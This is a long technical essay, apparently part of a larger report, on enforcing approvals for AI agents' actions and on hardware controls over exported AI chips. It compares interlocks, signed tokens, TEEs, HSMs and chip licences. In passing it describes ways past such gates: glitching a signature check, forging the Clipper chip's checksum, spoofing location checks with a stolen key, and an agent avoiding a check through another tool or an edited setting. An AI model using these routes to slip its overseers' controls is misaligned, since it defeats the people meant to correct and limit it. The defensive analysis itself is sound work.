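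Interlocks can also be bypassed or fail. A worker may tape down the door switch because the interlock slows the job. A relay's contacts can weld shut, and the fault may go unnoticed until somebody opens the door. Two relays in series, with a circuit that compares them, can keep the press from starting again after one has failed.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

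The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger electron beam. The beam struck a metal target, and a device then spread and weakened the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam without the X-ray equipment in position, the patient received an enormous dose.

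The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL left out many of these, relied on software checks instead, and reused some code from the earlier machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered "x" for X-rays by mistake, then quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a change completed within that time. Her screen showed the corrected treatment, but the machine was not set up for it. The machine fired, then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which did not indicate an overdose, so she pressed the key to proceed and it fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit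 of radiation dose, but later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area. He died about five months later. The same fault killed another patient treated at the hospital in April.

A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While preparing a treatment, the program added one to a variable on each pass and checked the position of the equipment only if the result was not zero. The variable could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. A payment gate with a similar fault, skipping its approval check once in 256 runs, would also pass most tests.

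The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler fault, but its protective circuits shut the machine down and blew fuses, and no patient received an overdose. This is unusually good evidence for independent hardware, because much the same software error occurred with and without it. The case also shows how a second barrier can hide a fault in the first. The blown fuses were a nuisance, and the error carried over into a machine without those circuits. If the bank blocks a large payment that has no approval, the payment company should find out why its own gate released it.

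Leveson and Turner concluded that designers should not make software solely responsible for safety, and that a single software error should not be able to cause a catastrophe. They thought correcting individual bugs was not enough, since complex software will always contain another. AECL eventually added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. Leveson and Turner did not blame the accidents on software alone. They also criticised AECL's overconfidence, its poor investigation of early reports and its unrealistic risk estimates, none of which an interlock would have fixed.

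### How a simple device can enforce a complicated decision

The Therac-20's circuits could detect a machine in a dangerous state, but they could not check whether a doctor had prescribed the treatment. Simple devices generally have this limit. Such a device can check a voltage against a threshold, a destination against a list, or a signature against a public key. To determine whether the $48,200 payment is justified, it would need the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's contract. A device programmed to evaluate those documents would be as hard to verify as the accounting system, and it would depend on records that the agent may be able to change.

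A signed token avoids this by separating the judgement from the enforcement. The manager and the policy service examine the invoice on ordinary computers. If they approve it, the approval service signs a token for the canonical payment. The device doesn't have to interpret the invoice. It only has to compare digests, verify the signature and check for reuse before it signs the instruction with the bank key.

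Even the check for reuse can be very simple. Instead of storing a list of nonces, the device can store the number c of the last token it accepted, in memory that survives a power cut. It accepts a token numbered n only if

n > c,

and sets c to n before it releases the payment. This takes one stored number and no clock. The drawback is that if token 42 arrives before token 41, the device will refuse token 41 and the manager has to approve that payment again. An unused token also stays valid until the device accepts a higher number, so the approval service would need a way to cancel one, such as a signed token that raises c without paying anybody. This may suit a company with a few large payments a day, but it would be a nuisance with hundreds.

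The device does not improve the decisions it enforces. If an intruder takes over the approval service, the device will accept whatever the intruder signs. For physical machines, a hard-wired limit can contain some of that damage. Suppose an agent at a waterworks requests a higher pump speed than usual, and an engineer approves a specific speed for one hour. The pump's controller can verify her signed token, while a separate pressure switch cuts the power above a fixed pressure, whatever the token permits. Payments have no such physical limit, but a daily cap enforced by the bank serves a similar purpose.

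### The drafts on execution finality

Sangam Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, has proposed a general design along these lines in several Internet-Drafts. These are documents that people submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation behind many internet standards. Das (2026), in *Computation Is Not Authority*, holds every consequential action back until two separate checks have succeeded. He has his own terms for the parts:

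| Das's term | What it means | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Act, in a Non-Effective State | A proposed action that cannot yet take effect | The agent's request to pay $48,200 |
| Protected Enforcement Domain | A protected validator that issues authority for one action | The policy and approval services |
| Finality Sink | The final verifier, at the point where the action would take effect | The device that holds the bank key |

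The validator checks the action against the policy, records evidence of its decision and issues an authority tied to the action's digest, its destination and one named sink. The sink makes its own checks before it allows the action, rather than relying on the validator's earlier answer. Das counts a firewall or policy engine as a sink only if completing the action without its checks is technically impossible, which is essentially what makes an approval binding.

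Most of Das's design resembles the approval tokens of Wang and of Wu and colleagues. Das also requires the sender to prove it holds a separate key, so a thief who copies the authority cannot use it without that key.

The design does not require hardware, although his description uses the word. The validator may be a TEE, an HSM or a protected operating system service. *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026) allows enforcement in software and treats a DPU as one optional place for it. Its main argument is that attesting a program does not approve each action the program later proposes.

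These drafts are one person's proposal, not IETF standards. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite one except as work in progress. The file names of these drafts begin with "draft-das", whereas those of drafts adopted by an IETF working group normally begin with "draft-ietf". The IETF lists a related draft, *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)* (Das, 2026), as an individual submission with no publication stream. The text has also been changing quickly. The first version of the hardware draft, from 26 August 2026, was titled *Hardware-Rooted National Control to Prevent Covert Intelligence Data Export* (Das, 2026). Das lists six pending patent applications on related ideas, which a company should look into before building the design.

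Das has published and timed only a software implementation, a Python program that passed all 58 of his own tests. In these tests, the sink rejected an authority if he had changed the action's destination or arguments, or if the authority had been issued for a different sink. Of 100 concurrent attempts to use the same authority, only one succeeded. In 5,000 timed runs, the full sequence took a median of 0.39 ms, and 95 per cent of runs took no more than 0.46 ms.

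The timings exclude the network and the payment itself. The validator and the sink were ordinary objects in one Python program, and the timed version used a shared secret key, so either could have forged the other's messages. Das says the program is not a hardware security boundary and that nobody should present its timings as those of an HSM, a TEE or a DPU. The program is also simply given the attestation result as a yes or no. Nobody appears to have measured the design on protective hardware yet.

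Das's program has the same gap as Wang's prototype, because a crash after the sink has used up the authority can leave it unclear whether the action happened. He also acknowledges that no software library can prove that every route to an effect passes through a sink.

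## Gates on machines that the gated party owns

A bank can refuse a payment from a signing device that a company has pried open, because the money moves on the bank's own ledger. No outside party can block a computation this way. When a government wants to stop a foreign company from running large AI training jobs on exported chips without approval, the protected effect is the training itself, which happens inside machines the company owns. The company has years to study the chips, can destroy spare ones in experiments, and controls the power and the network cable. It therefore belongs to the last class of gated party, the physical owner.

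The owner can also cut the machine off from the approver. If a chip runs until it receives a stop command, the owner can keep it running by unplugging the network cable. The gate therefore has to require fresh permission to continue, so that the chip stops if no message arrives.

### Permissive action links

The United States faced a similar problem around 1960, when it kept nuclear weapons at its NATO allies' bases. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist who toured the bases with members of Congress, recalled allied aircraft carrying American bombs with a single American sentry on guard. In June 1962, President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered permissive action links for these weapons. These are locks inside a weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without a code.

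The troops who have the weapon do not have the code to unlock it. Higher command sends the code when it authorises use. Early locks used four-digit codes, and someone trying one every ten seconds could go through all 10,000 combinations in 28 hours, so later locks stopped accepting codes after a few wrong attempts.

A thief might try to remove the lock instead. The details are classified, but the computer scientist Steven Bellovin concludes from the public evidence he collected in *Permissive Action Links* that the lock sits deep inside the weapon. Cutting it out should damage parts the weapon needs to work. The thief would still have the nuclear material and might eventually build something from it, so the lock also gives troops time to recover the weapon. A government usually has no way to recover chips it has exported.

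In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes an "always/never" dilemma. Commanders want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, but a stricter lock makes a legitimate order more likely to fail. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair is right, the people the lock was meant to restrain all knew the code.

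### An allowance that runs out

An offline licence applies the idea of a code held elsewhere to a chip. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe it in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) as a possible condition for exporting AI chips that US rules would otherwise restrict. One version would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity, the licence issuer's public key, and a counter of operations performed, which starts at zero.
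2. The owner asks for a licence and sends the issuer the chip's identity and current count.
3. The issuer decides whether this owner may continue. If so, it signs a licence that names the chip and a new upper limit for the counter.
4. The owner loads the licence, from a memory stick if necessary. The chip never has to be online.
5. The chip verifies the signature and its own identity, and stores the new limit if it is higher than the old one.
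6. The counter rises as the chip works. It is kept in protected memory, so switching off the power does not reset it.
7. When the counter reaches the limit, the chip refuses further work.

The licence names the chip, so the owner cannot use it on other chips. Because the limit is a lifetime total, loading the same licence again has no effect. The chip needs no clock, which the owner could set back.

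Suppose a chip performs r = 10¹⁵ operations a second and its licence allows another N = 10²² operations. It can run for

N / r = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

If the issuer withdraws its approval the day after signing, the chip can still work for almost four months, or longer if the owner uses it only part of the time. A smaller allowance takes effect sooner but needs more renewals:

| Operations per licence | Running time at full speed | Renewals a year for 100,000 chips |
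|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 116 days | 315,000 |
| 10²¹ | 11.6 days | 3.2 million |
| 10²⁰ | 28 hours | 32 million |

Software could handle 32 million licence renewals a year, but if the issuer had a two-day outage, owners of chips with 28-hour licences would lose their computing. This is another case of Feaver's dilemma, in which controls that block unauthorised use can also block authorised use.

A thousand chips, each with the 10²² licence, can together perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An owner who expects to lose approval could start that training run immediately and finish before any chip stopped. The licence also approves an amount of computation for any program, so it is closer to permission to spend $100,000 than to approval of invoice 7731. RAND's paper pairs the licence with a "fixed set"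 mechanism, which would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. This would make it harder to build a large training cluster from many small purchases.

No chipmaker is publicly known to have sold AI chips with such a licence, but many of the parts exist. James Petrie, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), argues that a firmware update could, within about a year, add a minimal version to existing chips that can verify their firmware, refuse older versions and store data securely. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 can do all three. He acknowledges that this version would be open to physical attack. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also finds that much of the required technology is already in use, but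 that it would need hardening before it could resist a determined owner.

### Opening the chip

An owner who wants to get past the licence can try to reset the counter, replace the issuer's public key, or make the chip skip the check. In 2011, hobbyists did the last of these to the Xbox 360 games console, which was supposed to run only software signed by Microsoft. They added a circuit that slowed the processor and sent it a very short reset pulse just as it compared two digests, which often made it treat different digests as equal. When the pulse failed, the circuit tried again. The cryptography was sound, but the owner could disturb the hardware running it as many times as he liked.

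Some HSMs have a tamper response to such attacks. A mesh of fine wires surrounds the circuits, and if a drill cuts a wire, a battery-powered circuit erases the keys. On an AI chip, the same circuit could erase the secret the chip needs to accept a licence, so defeating the protection should destroy what the attacker wanted, as with the nuclear lock.

AI chips are harder to enclose than HSMs. They can draw hundreds of watts, so pipes or metal plates must pass through the enclosure to carry heat out, and many fast data connections must pass through it too. If the enclosure has a tamper-detecting mesh, the battery that powers it could run down in a warehouse. If a jolt in transit sets off the mesh, the buyer loses a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars, but making the mesh less sensitive to avoid this also makes it easier for an attacker to drill through undetected.

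An attack also costs less per chip when the owner uses it on more chips, because the development cost is spread across them. Suppose an attack costs $2 million to develop and $3,000 to apply to each chip. The total is then $23,000 per chip for 100 chips, but $3,200 per chip for 10,000. Tamper protection can still be worthwhile if it keeps the cost of applying the attack to each chip high. A flaw in the licence software would be much worse, because the owner could exploit it on every chip for almost nothing.

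Software defeated Nvidia's attempt to limit how owners used its graphics cards. In 2021 Nvidia sold the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that slowed Ethereum cryptocurrency mining. It then accidentally published a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations. By May 2022, mining software could also get around the limiter on later cards. The limiter was a commercial measure with weaker protection than an export control would need, but the cards' owners had much less to gain from bypassing it than a government that wants AI chips would have from bypassing an export control.

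### The issuer's key and the issuer's power

An attacker who opens one chip cannot write licences for others, because the chip contains only the issuer's public key. Stealing the issuer's private key, however, would let an attacker license every chip. The issuer could replace a stolen key with an update, but the chips' owners would have to install it, and those with forged licences have no reason to. In a similar case in 2022, hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which criminals used to sign malware. Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, even though the certificates had already expired.

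A hardware security module (HSM) with a quorum makes the issuer's private key harder to steal. The chipmaker could also limit the damage from a theft by installing several public keys in advance, each valid for only part of the counter's range. If a chip accepts the first key only up to 3 × 10²² operations, a thief who steals the matching private key gains at most about a year of computing per chip. The issuer would have to store the later private keys separately from the first.

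None of this protects owners from the issuer. A government that can let a chip's licence lapse because of a dangerous training run can also do so during a tariff dispute. It may also learn from renewal requests how heavily each customer uses its chips. If several countries held the signing keys jointly, no single government could stop a customer's chips, but a few of them could block action against an ally. Longer licences protect customers from sudden pressure but weaken the gate equally, because the issuer must wait longer for any chip to stop.

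### Checking what the chip computes

More ambitious proposals would have the chip examine the computation itself. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funding agency, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose one such system, FlexHEG. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the chip from tampering.

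*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to build these guarantees, from firmware changes to new hardware. It concentrates on an "interlock", which gives the guarantee processor direct access to the chip's data paths. The processor could then count the operations in a training run and block data from leaving once the run passes its limit. Encrypted links could also keep a chip from joining a cluster that contains chips without the same protection. The rules can be updated, so countries could agree on a training limit now and add required safety tests later. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that a buyer in a rival country can check it for hidden functions.

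Petrie and Aarne think such mechanisms could be developed by 2027. However, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes FlexHEG modules as "conceptual" and recommends working on offline licences and fixed sets in parallel. The claims of feasibility also come from a small group of people. Petrie wrote the firmware proposal as well, and Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report.

This flexibility means that whoever can sign new rules controls every chip, including for purposes that the buyers never accepted. An open design does not prove that the factory followed it. The guarantee processor also has to recognise the computation it is meant to restrict. Counting operations is fairly simple, but a developer might split one training run into several jobs that each look harmless.

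Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. Let c be the program, π the proof and S the specification. The chip would run c only if

Check(c, π, S) = valid.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, and the checker can be small enough for people to examine closely. A powerful, untrusted AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof, and the chip would reject an invalid proof however persuasive the system was.

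The idea builds on proof-carrying code from the 1990s. George Necula and Peter Lee had an operating system accept small network-filtering programs only if each came with a proof that it would not access forbidden memory. That property is easy to state precisely, but nobody knows how to write a specification that means "this model will not help anyone build a weapon", and a proof of the wrong specification would still pass the check. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world can be no better than the models and data they start from. This limit also applies to the chip, because a proof assumes that the hardware executes the checker correctly, and the Xbox attack broke that assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper is a research agenda, and no AI chip enforces such proofs on the models it runs.

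### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia rejects hardware controls of this kind. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post notes that GPUs are also used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes Nvidia's warning that such a function would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

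CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip. In 1993 the US government promoted this chip for encrypting telephone calls, with spare keys that officials could use to listen in. The chip was meant to work only if it sent a data field that let officials find the right key. A 16-bit checksum protected the field, but in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could find a false field that passed the check in about 65,000 tries on average. The user then had strong encryption without officials being able to listen in. The gate failed because the user owned the machine and could keep guessing.

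These objections apply to some proposals more than others. Nvidia's post objects to controls that disable a GPU remotely "without user knowledge and consent". An offline licence that the seller discloses has no remote switch, so a hacker cannot turn off a chip by sending it a message. But an attacker who shuts down the issuer for long enough that licences expire can stop every chip, and a medical scanner would then stop working just as if someone had switched it off. A rule could exempt chips for medical equipment, but smugglers would then try to obtain those chips.

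Buyers' distrust is already a commercial problem. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that they did. If suspicion alone causes this much trouble, a real lock controlled from Washington could push customers towards chips made elsewhere, where the lock would have no effect. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it may still be right.

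### What the Chip Security Act demands

The US Chip Security Act was still a bill on 4 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 in March (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), and its supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defence bill. Unnamed sources told Eastland that the last lawmaker whose consent the supporters needed had agreed on 3 December (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet published the final text of the defence bill or passed it, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

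The bill aims to detect smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days, as TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June allows a year and a wider choice of mechanisms:

- audits or inventories at the customer's site;
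- regular statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which a chip answers a trusted server;
- other methods that the Commerce Department finds convincing.

A location check times a chip's reply to a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives t milliseconds after the server's request puts the chip at most 150 × t kilometres away, or 1,500 kilometres for a 10-millisecond reply. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. However, someone who extracts the chip's secret key could leave a cheap computer near the server to answer in its place.

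None of these mechanisms is an execution gate, because a chip that fails an audit or a location check can keep computing. The June text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It does not forbid such measures, however, and the department would later assess stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could then require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates from the similar March text that this might take about four years. Eastland's sources said the chip bills had changed little in the final negotiations, so the final Act probably requires no gate either, but only the published text can confirm this.

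Export licences under current US law also differ from offline licences because they are legal permissions for the exporter, and the chip runs without checking for one. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November requires export licences for more shipments of advanced chips, including those for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

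The dispute about feasibility has also mostly concerned tracking. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this and put nothing in writing.

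On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the customer's server that reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia, with hardware attestation on the newer generations. As described, the program only reports, so if a customer removes it, Nvidia may notice that the reports have stopped, but the chips will keep working.

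## Comparing strength, cost and remaining risk

The payment company does not need a chip that resists its owner, but it still has to choose among the other gates. The table compares all eight options, assuming the company sets each one up well and leaves no other route open. The second column gives the most difficult class of gated party, out of six, that each option should stop. Entries are judgements unless marked M (measured value), P (figure based on published prices) or V (vendor's claim).

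| Option | Strongest gated party withstood | What must be trusted | Added delay | Money and skill needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | None reliably | The model and every text it reads | None | Minutes of writing | The model ignores the instruction |
| Check in the agent's program | Mistaken agent | The program, its files and its settings | Usually under 0.4 ms (M) | Days of ordinary programming | Another tool or an edited setting avoids the check |
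| Separate process with credential broker | Agent that searches for another route | The broker, its machine and its administrators | About 2 ms per decision (M) | Weeks of programming and a small server | A forgotten credential still works |
| Check at the target service | Physical owner of the company's machines | The bank and the approver's login | The approver's time | Often just a setting at the bank | The bank approves a payment it knows little about |
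| Hardware key with approver confirmation | Administrator, if the bank or an HSM checks the signature | The approver's display and the registration of keys | About 7 ms (M), plus the approver's time | $58 a key (P); up to $42,000 a year for an HSM (P) | The approver confirms a bad payment |
| TEE | Host operator without physical access | The processor's maker and the measured program | 25–38% on an agent's responses (M) | About $1,590 a year in hosting (P); specialist engineers | A new processor flaw exposes the key |
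| Separate device | Administrator of the server, if others run the device | The device's maker, wiring and update system | Unknown for payments; milliseconds to quarantine an agent (V) | New hardware; network and firmware skills | Traffic takes another cable |
| Tamper-resistant chip | Physical owner with a limited budget | The chip's maker and the licence issuer | Not measured | Years of chip design | One software flaw opens every chip |

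A later row is not always a better choice. The bank's rule usually costs less than a TEE. It also stops more kinds of gated party, because it runs on machines that neither the agent nor the company's administrators control.

### How much the delay matters

For payments above $10,000, the manager's review takes much longer than the computing. Pollishetty and Cargill's gateway took a median of 3.5 ms to answer a call with a request for approval, and 3.4 ms to verify the passkey's reply. The manager might spend three minutes reading invoice 7731. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that a full hardware attestation takes about 1.18 seconds for a confidential virtual machine with a protected graphics processor, excluding network delays. Repeating it for each of 500 payments a year would add about ten minutes in total, but the company needs the attestation only when the payment service starts.

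Delay matters more when an agent makes many small calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says a simple permission check takes microseconds, but judging whether a call fits the agent's task may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 ms each, 200 of these judgments would add 20 seconds to a session. Skipping low-stakes calls, reusing old answers without looking at the new context, and checking calls in batches would reduce the delay, but the paper warns that all three leave openings for an attacker.

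Simpler checks are fast enough to run without shortcuts. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) timed workflows that each read one file and wrote another. A workflow took 2.28 ms without any check, and most of the checks tested added between 0.03 and 0.31 ms.

A company can also send routine calls down a quick path and doubtful ones to a slower review. An attacker will then try to confuse the program that sorts them. In the design by Ding and colleagues, uncertainty can only raise a call's risk class, so confusing the program leads to more checks.

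*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes running the policy decision next to the agent's runtime to avoid the delay of a network call. It estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds. For supplier payments, moving the decision closer to the agent would be a poor tradeoff, because it saves a few milliseconds and may put the decision back within the agent's reach.

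### Current prices for keys and HSMs

In late November 2026, Yubico's *USB-A YubiKey 5 NFC Two Factor Security Key* page listed the key at $58. Three approvers with a spare each would need six keys, which would cost $348. Yubico also sells a simpler series from $29, which supports WebAuthn and would be enough for most approvals. Keys with a fingerprint reader start at $98, and versions validated for government use start at $88.

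HSM prices vary far more. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists an elliptic-curve signing key in a shared HSM at about $2.50 a month and a single-tenant HSM service at $3,500 a month, or $42,000 a year. AWS gives an example with two dedicated HSMs at $1.60 an hour each, or $28,032 a year for both. Yubico's small YubiHSM 2 is a one-time purchase starting at $650.

The higher price mainly buys isolation. Google Cloud says its single-tenant service separates a customer's keys from other customers and from Google's operators, and includes quorum-based administration. With either the $30-a-year key or the $42,000-a-year service, the company still needs a separate check of the manager's approval for each payment.

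A dedicated HSM also needs someone to maintain it. HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m medium Instance Type* describes long login delays on a newer AWS model when many programs logged in at once. AWS released a fix in December 2025, but customers with older clusters had to reset their HSM users' passwords. A company with no one maintaining its HSM might not have known to do this.

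### The order of hardening

The company should close open routes first, because protecting the payment service's key doesn't stop a thief who can add a line to the bulk payment file. This step mostly takes staff time. The company cancels unneeded bank logins and asks the bank to require the manager's authorisation for every kind of instruction above $10,000. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and testing permissions in combination, since a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass controls elsewhere.

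Some routes expose too little money to be worth closing. If the office has a payment card with a limit of $1,000 a month, a thief could take at most $12,000 in a year. If the chance of such a theft is 1 per cent a year, the expected yearly loss is $120, which is less than the cost of the staff time needed to replace the card with something safer.

Next, the company moves the bank credential out of the agent's reach and into a broker or the payment service. It has to cancel the old credential on the same day, since a copy may remain in a log or a script. OpenAI's guide notes that a broker can stop issuing new access while its earlier tokens keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. Building the broker takes substantial software work. Pollishetty and Cargill's gateway, which also handles approvals, has about 5,600 lines of Python. A small firm can skip this step if its agent only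 drafts payments and a person releases each one at the bank, because the agent then has no credential that can move money.

Once the agent has no credential and no other route, an attacker's easiest target may be the manager's login. Security keys for all three approvers and a second check of the payment in the bank's own app cost little, so most companies should use both. Pollishetty and Cargill's gateway also protects key registration by requiring a one-time token from a separate channel before anyone can register a first passkey.

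Adding approvers is worthwhile only up to a point. At three minutes per approval, each approver spends 25 hours a year on 500 payments, which costs $1,500 at $60 an hour. If the payments average $25,000 and one in a thousand is wrong, the company would lose $12,500 a year without any approval. The table assumes that each approver independently notices half of the bad payments that the others miss.

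| Approver | Extra loss prevented per year | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| First | $6,250 | $1,500 |
| Second | $3,125 | $1,500 |
| Third | $1,563 | $1,500 |

The third approver is barely worth the time, even before the company counts late payments. If all three approvers see the same false screen, the second and third may add almost no protection, as the earlier quorum arithmetic showed. A dedicated HSM is also hard to justify here if the bank verifies the manager's signature itself.

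Protecting the gate from its host comes last because it needs the most skill and its value depends on how much an intruder could still take after the other steps.

### When a TEE pays for itself

Let C be the yearly cost of a protection, L the loss from one bypass, and Δp the amount by which the protection lowers the yearly chance of a bypass. The protection pays for itself if

Δp > C / L.

The enclave server that Jin and colleagues used costs $0.1816 an hour more than their small ordinary server, or about $1,590 a year. If a bypass would cost $40,000, the enclave server has to lower the yearly chance of one by about four percentage points to break even. If a bypass would cost $5 million, it has to lower that chance by only about 0.03 points, or prevent one bypass in roughly 3,100 years.

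The same company could face either loss. Suppose it has $5 million in its account. If the payment service's key alone can release any payment, an intruder who steals the key could take everything. If the bank requires the manager's authorisation above $10,000 and limits smaller payments to $40,000 a day, the intruder gets about $40,000, as long as someone notices within a day. The bank's rule removes most of the reason for buying the TEE. A company that installed the TEE first might never find out that changing its settings at the bank would have been enough.

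Engineering time affects the yearly cost more than hosting does. If the TEE takes eight weeks of work at $4,000 a week and the company spreads that $32,000 over four years, the yearly cost rises from $1,590 to $9,590. The next table compares this with the other purchases. It spreads the cost of the six security keys over five years and counts only payments to suppliers, except in the row that includes engineering.

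| Protection | Yearly cost | Reduction needed, $40,000 loss | Reduction needed, $5 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six security keys | $70 | 0.17 points | 0.001 points |
| TEE, hosting only | $1,590 | 4.0 points | 0.03 points |
| TEE, hosting and engineering | $9,590 | 24 points | 0.19 points |
| Two dedicated HSMs at AWS | $28,032 | 70 points | 0.56 points |
| Single-tenant HSM at Google | $42,000 | Cannot pay for itself | 0.84 points |

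Hosting can cost much less than in the study. In May 2026, Holori's *AWS m5.xlarge Price* still listed the same server at $0.192 an hour, but at $0.083 with a three-year commitment. The three-year rate would cut the extra cost to about $640 a year if the small server's price stayed the same. A confidential virtual machine may cost even less for a company that already rents a suitable server. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* adds 10 per cent to the hourly rate for turning on AMD's SEV-SNP, or $175 a year on a server at $0.20 an hour.

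Nobody knows Δp for a payment gate, so the company has to calculate the reduction that would justify the TEE's cost and judge whether it is plausible. With engineering included and $5 million at risk, the TEE has to prevent a bypass at about one in 520 similar companies each year. A firm that rents servers from a provider it hardly knows may find that plausible. With $40,000 at risk, the TEE would have to prevent a bypass at almost a quarter of such companies each year, which is hard to believe. A company that would close after losing $5 million may reasonably pay more than the formula allows.

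A separate device makes sense if the company wants one box to control many agents' servers, or if the receiving service has no approval rule of its own. This company's bank already runs its system on a separate machine under separate administration. A tamper-resistant chip is worth considering only if the protected effect happens inside equipment that the gated party owns.

### Does an agent need a hardware gate?

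Vendors and researchers disagree about whether software can control AI agents at all. The summary of a June 2026 talk at CC Summit (2026) claims that all governance of agents is software and that "everything lives in the same trust boundary as the agent itself". Anyone who takes over the agent's runtime could ignore policies, steal credentials and forge logs. The speaker, whose team built a software toolkit for governing agents, proposes TEEs to close these gaps.

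TechRadar's opinion piece *AI agents are inside the enterprise* argues that breaches of networks and office computers continued until companies adopted hardware protections, such as TPM chips, and that agents will repeat the pattern. But breaches did not stop after companies adopted the hardware, and the piece gives no figures to separate its effect from everything else that changed in those decades.

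On the software side, *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes a deterministic function that takes a tool call, the agent's permissions and a policy, and returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate" with a signed log entry. OpenAI's guide relies on narrow permissions, credential brokers, isolation and rules at the affected service. It calls instructions alone a weak defence. Advisory checks, such as a second model's opinion, should in its view never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Its list of first actions for security chiefs includes no special hardware, but it does not claim that hardware is useless, so the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest.

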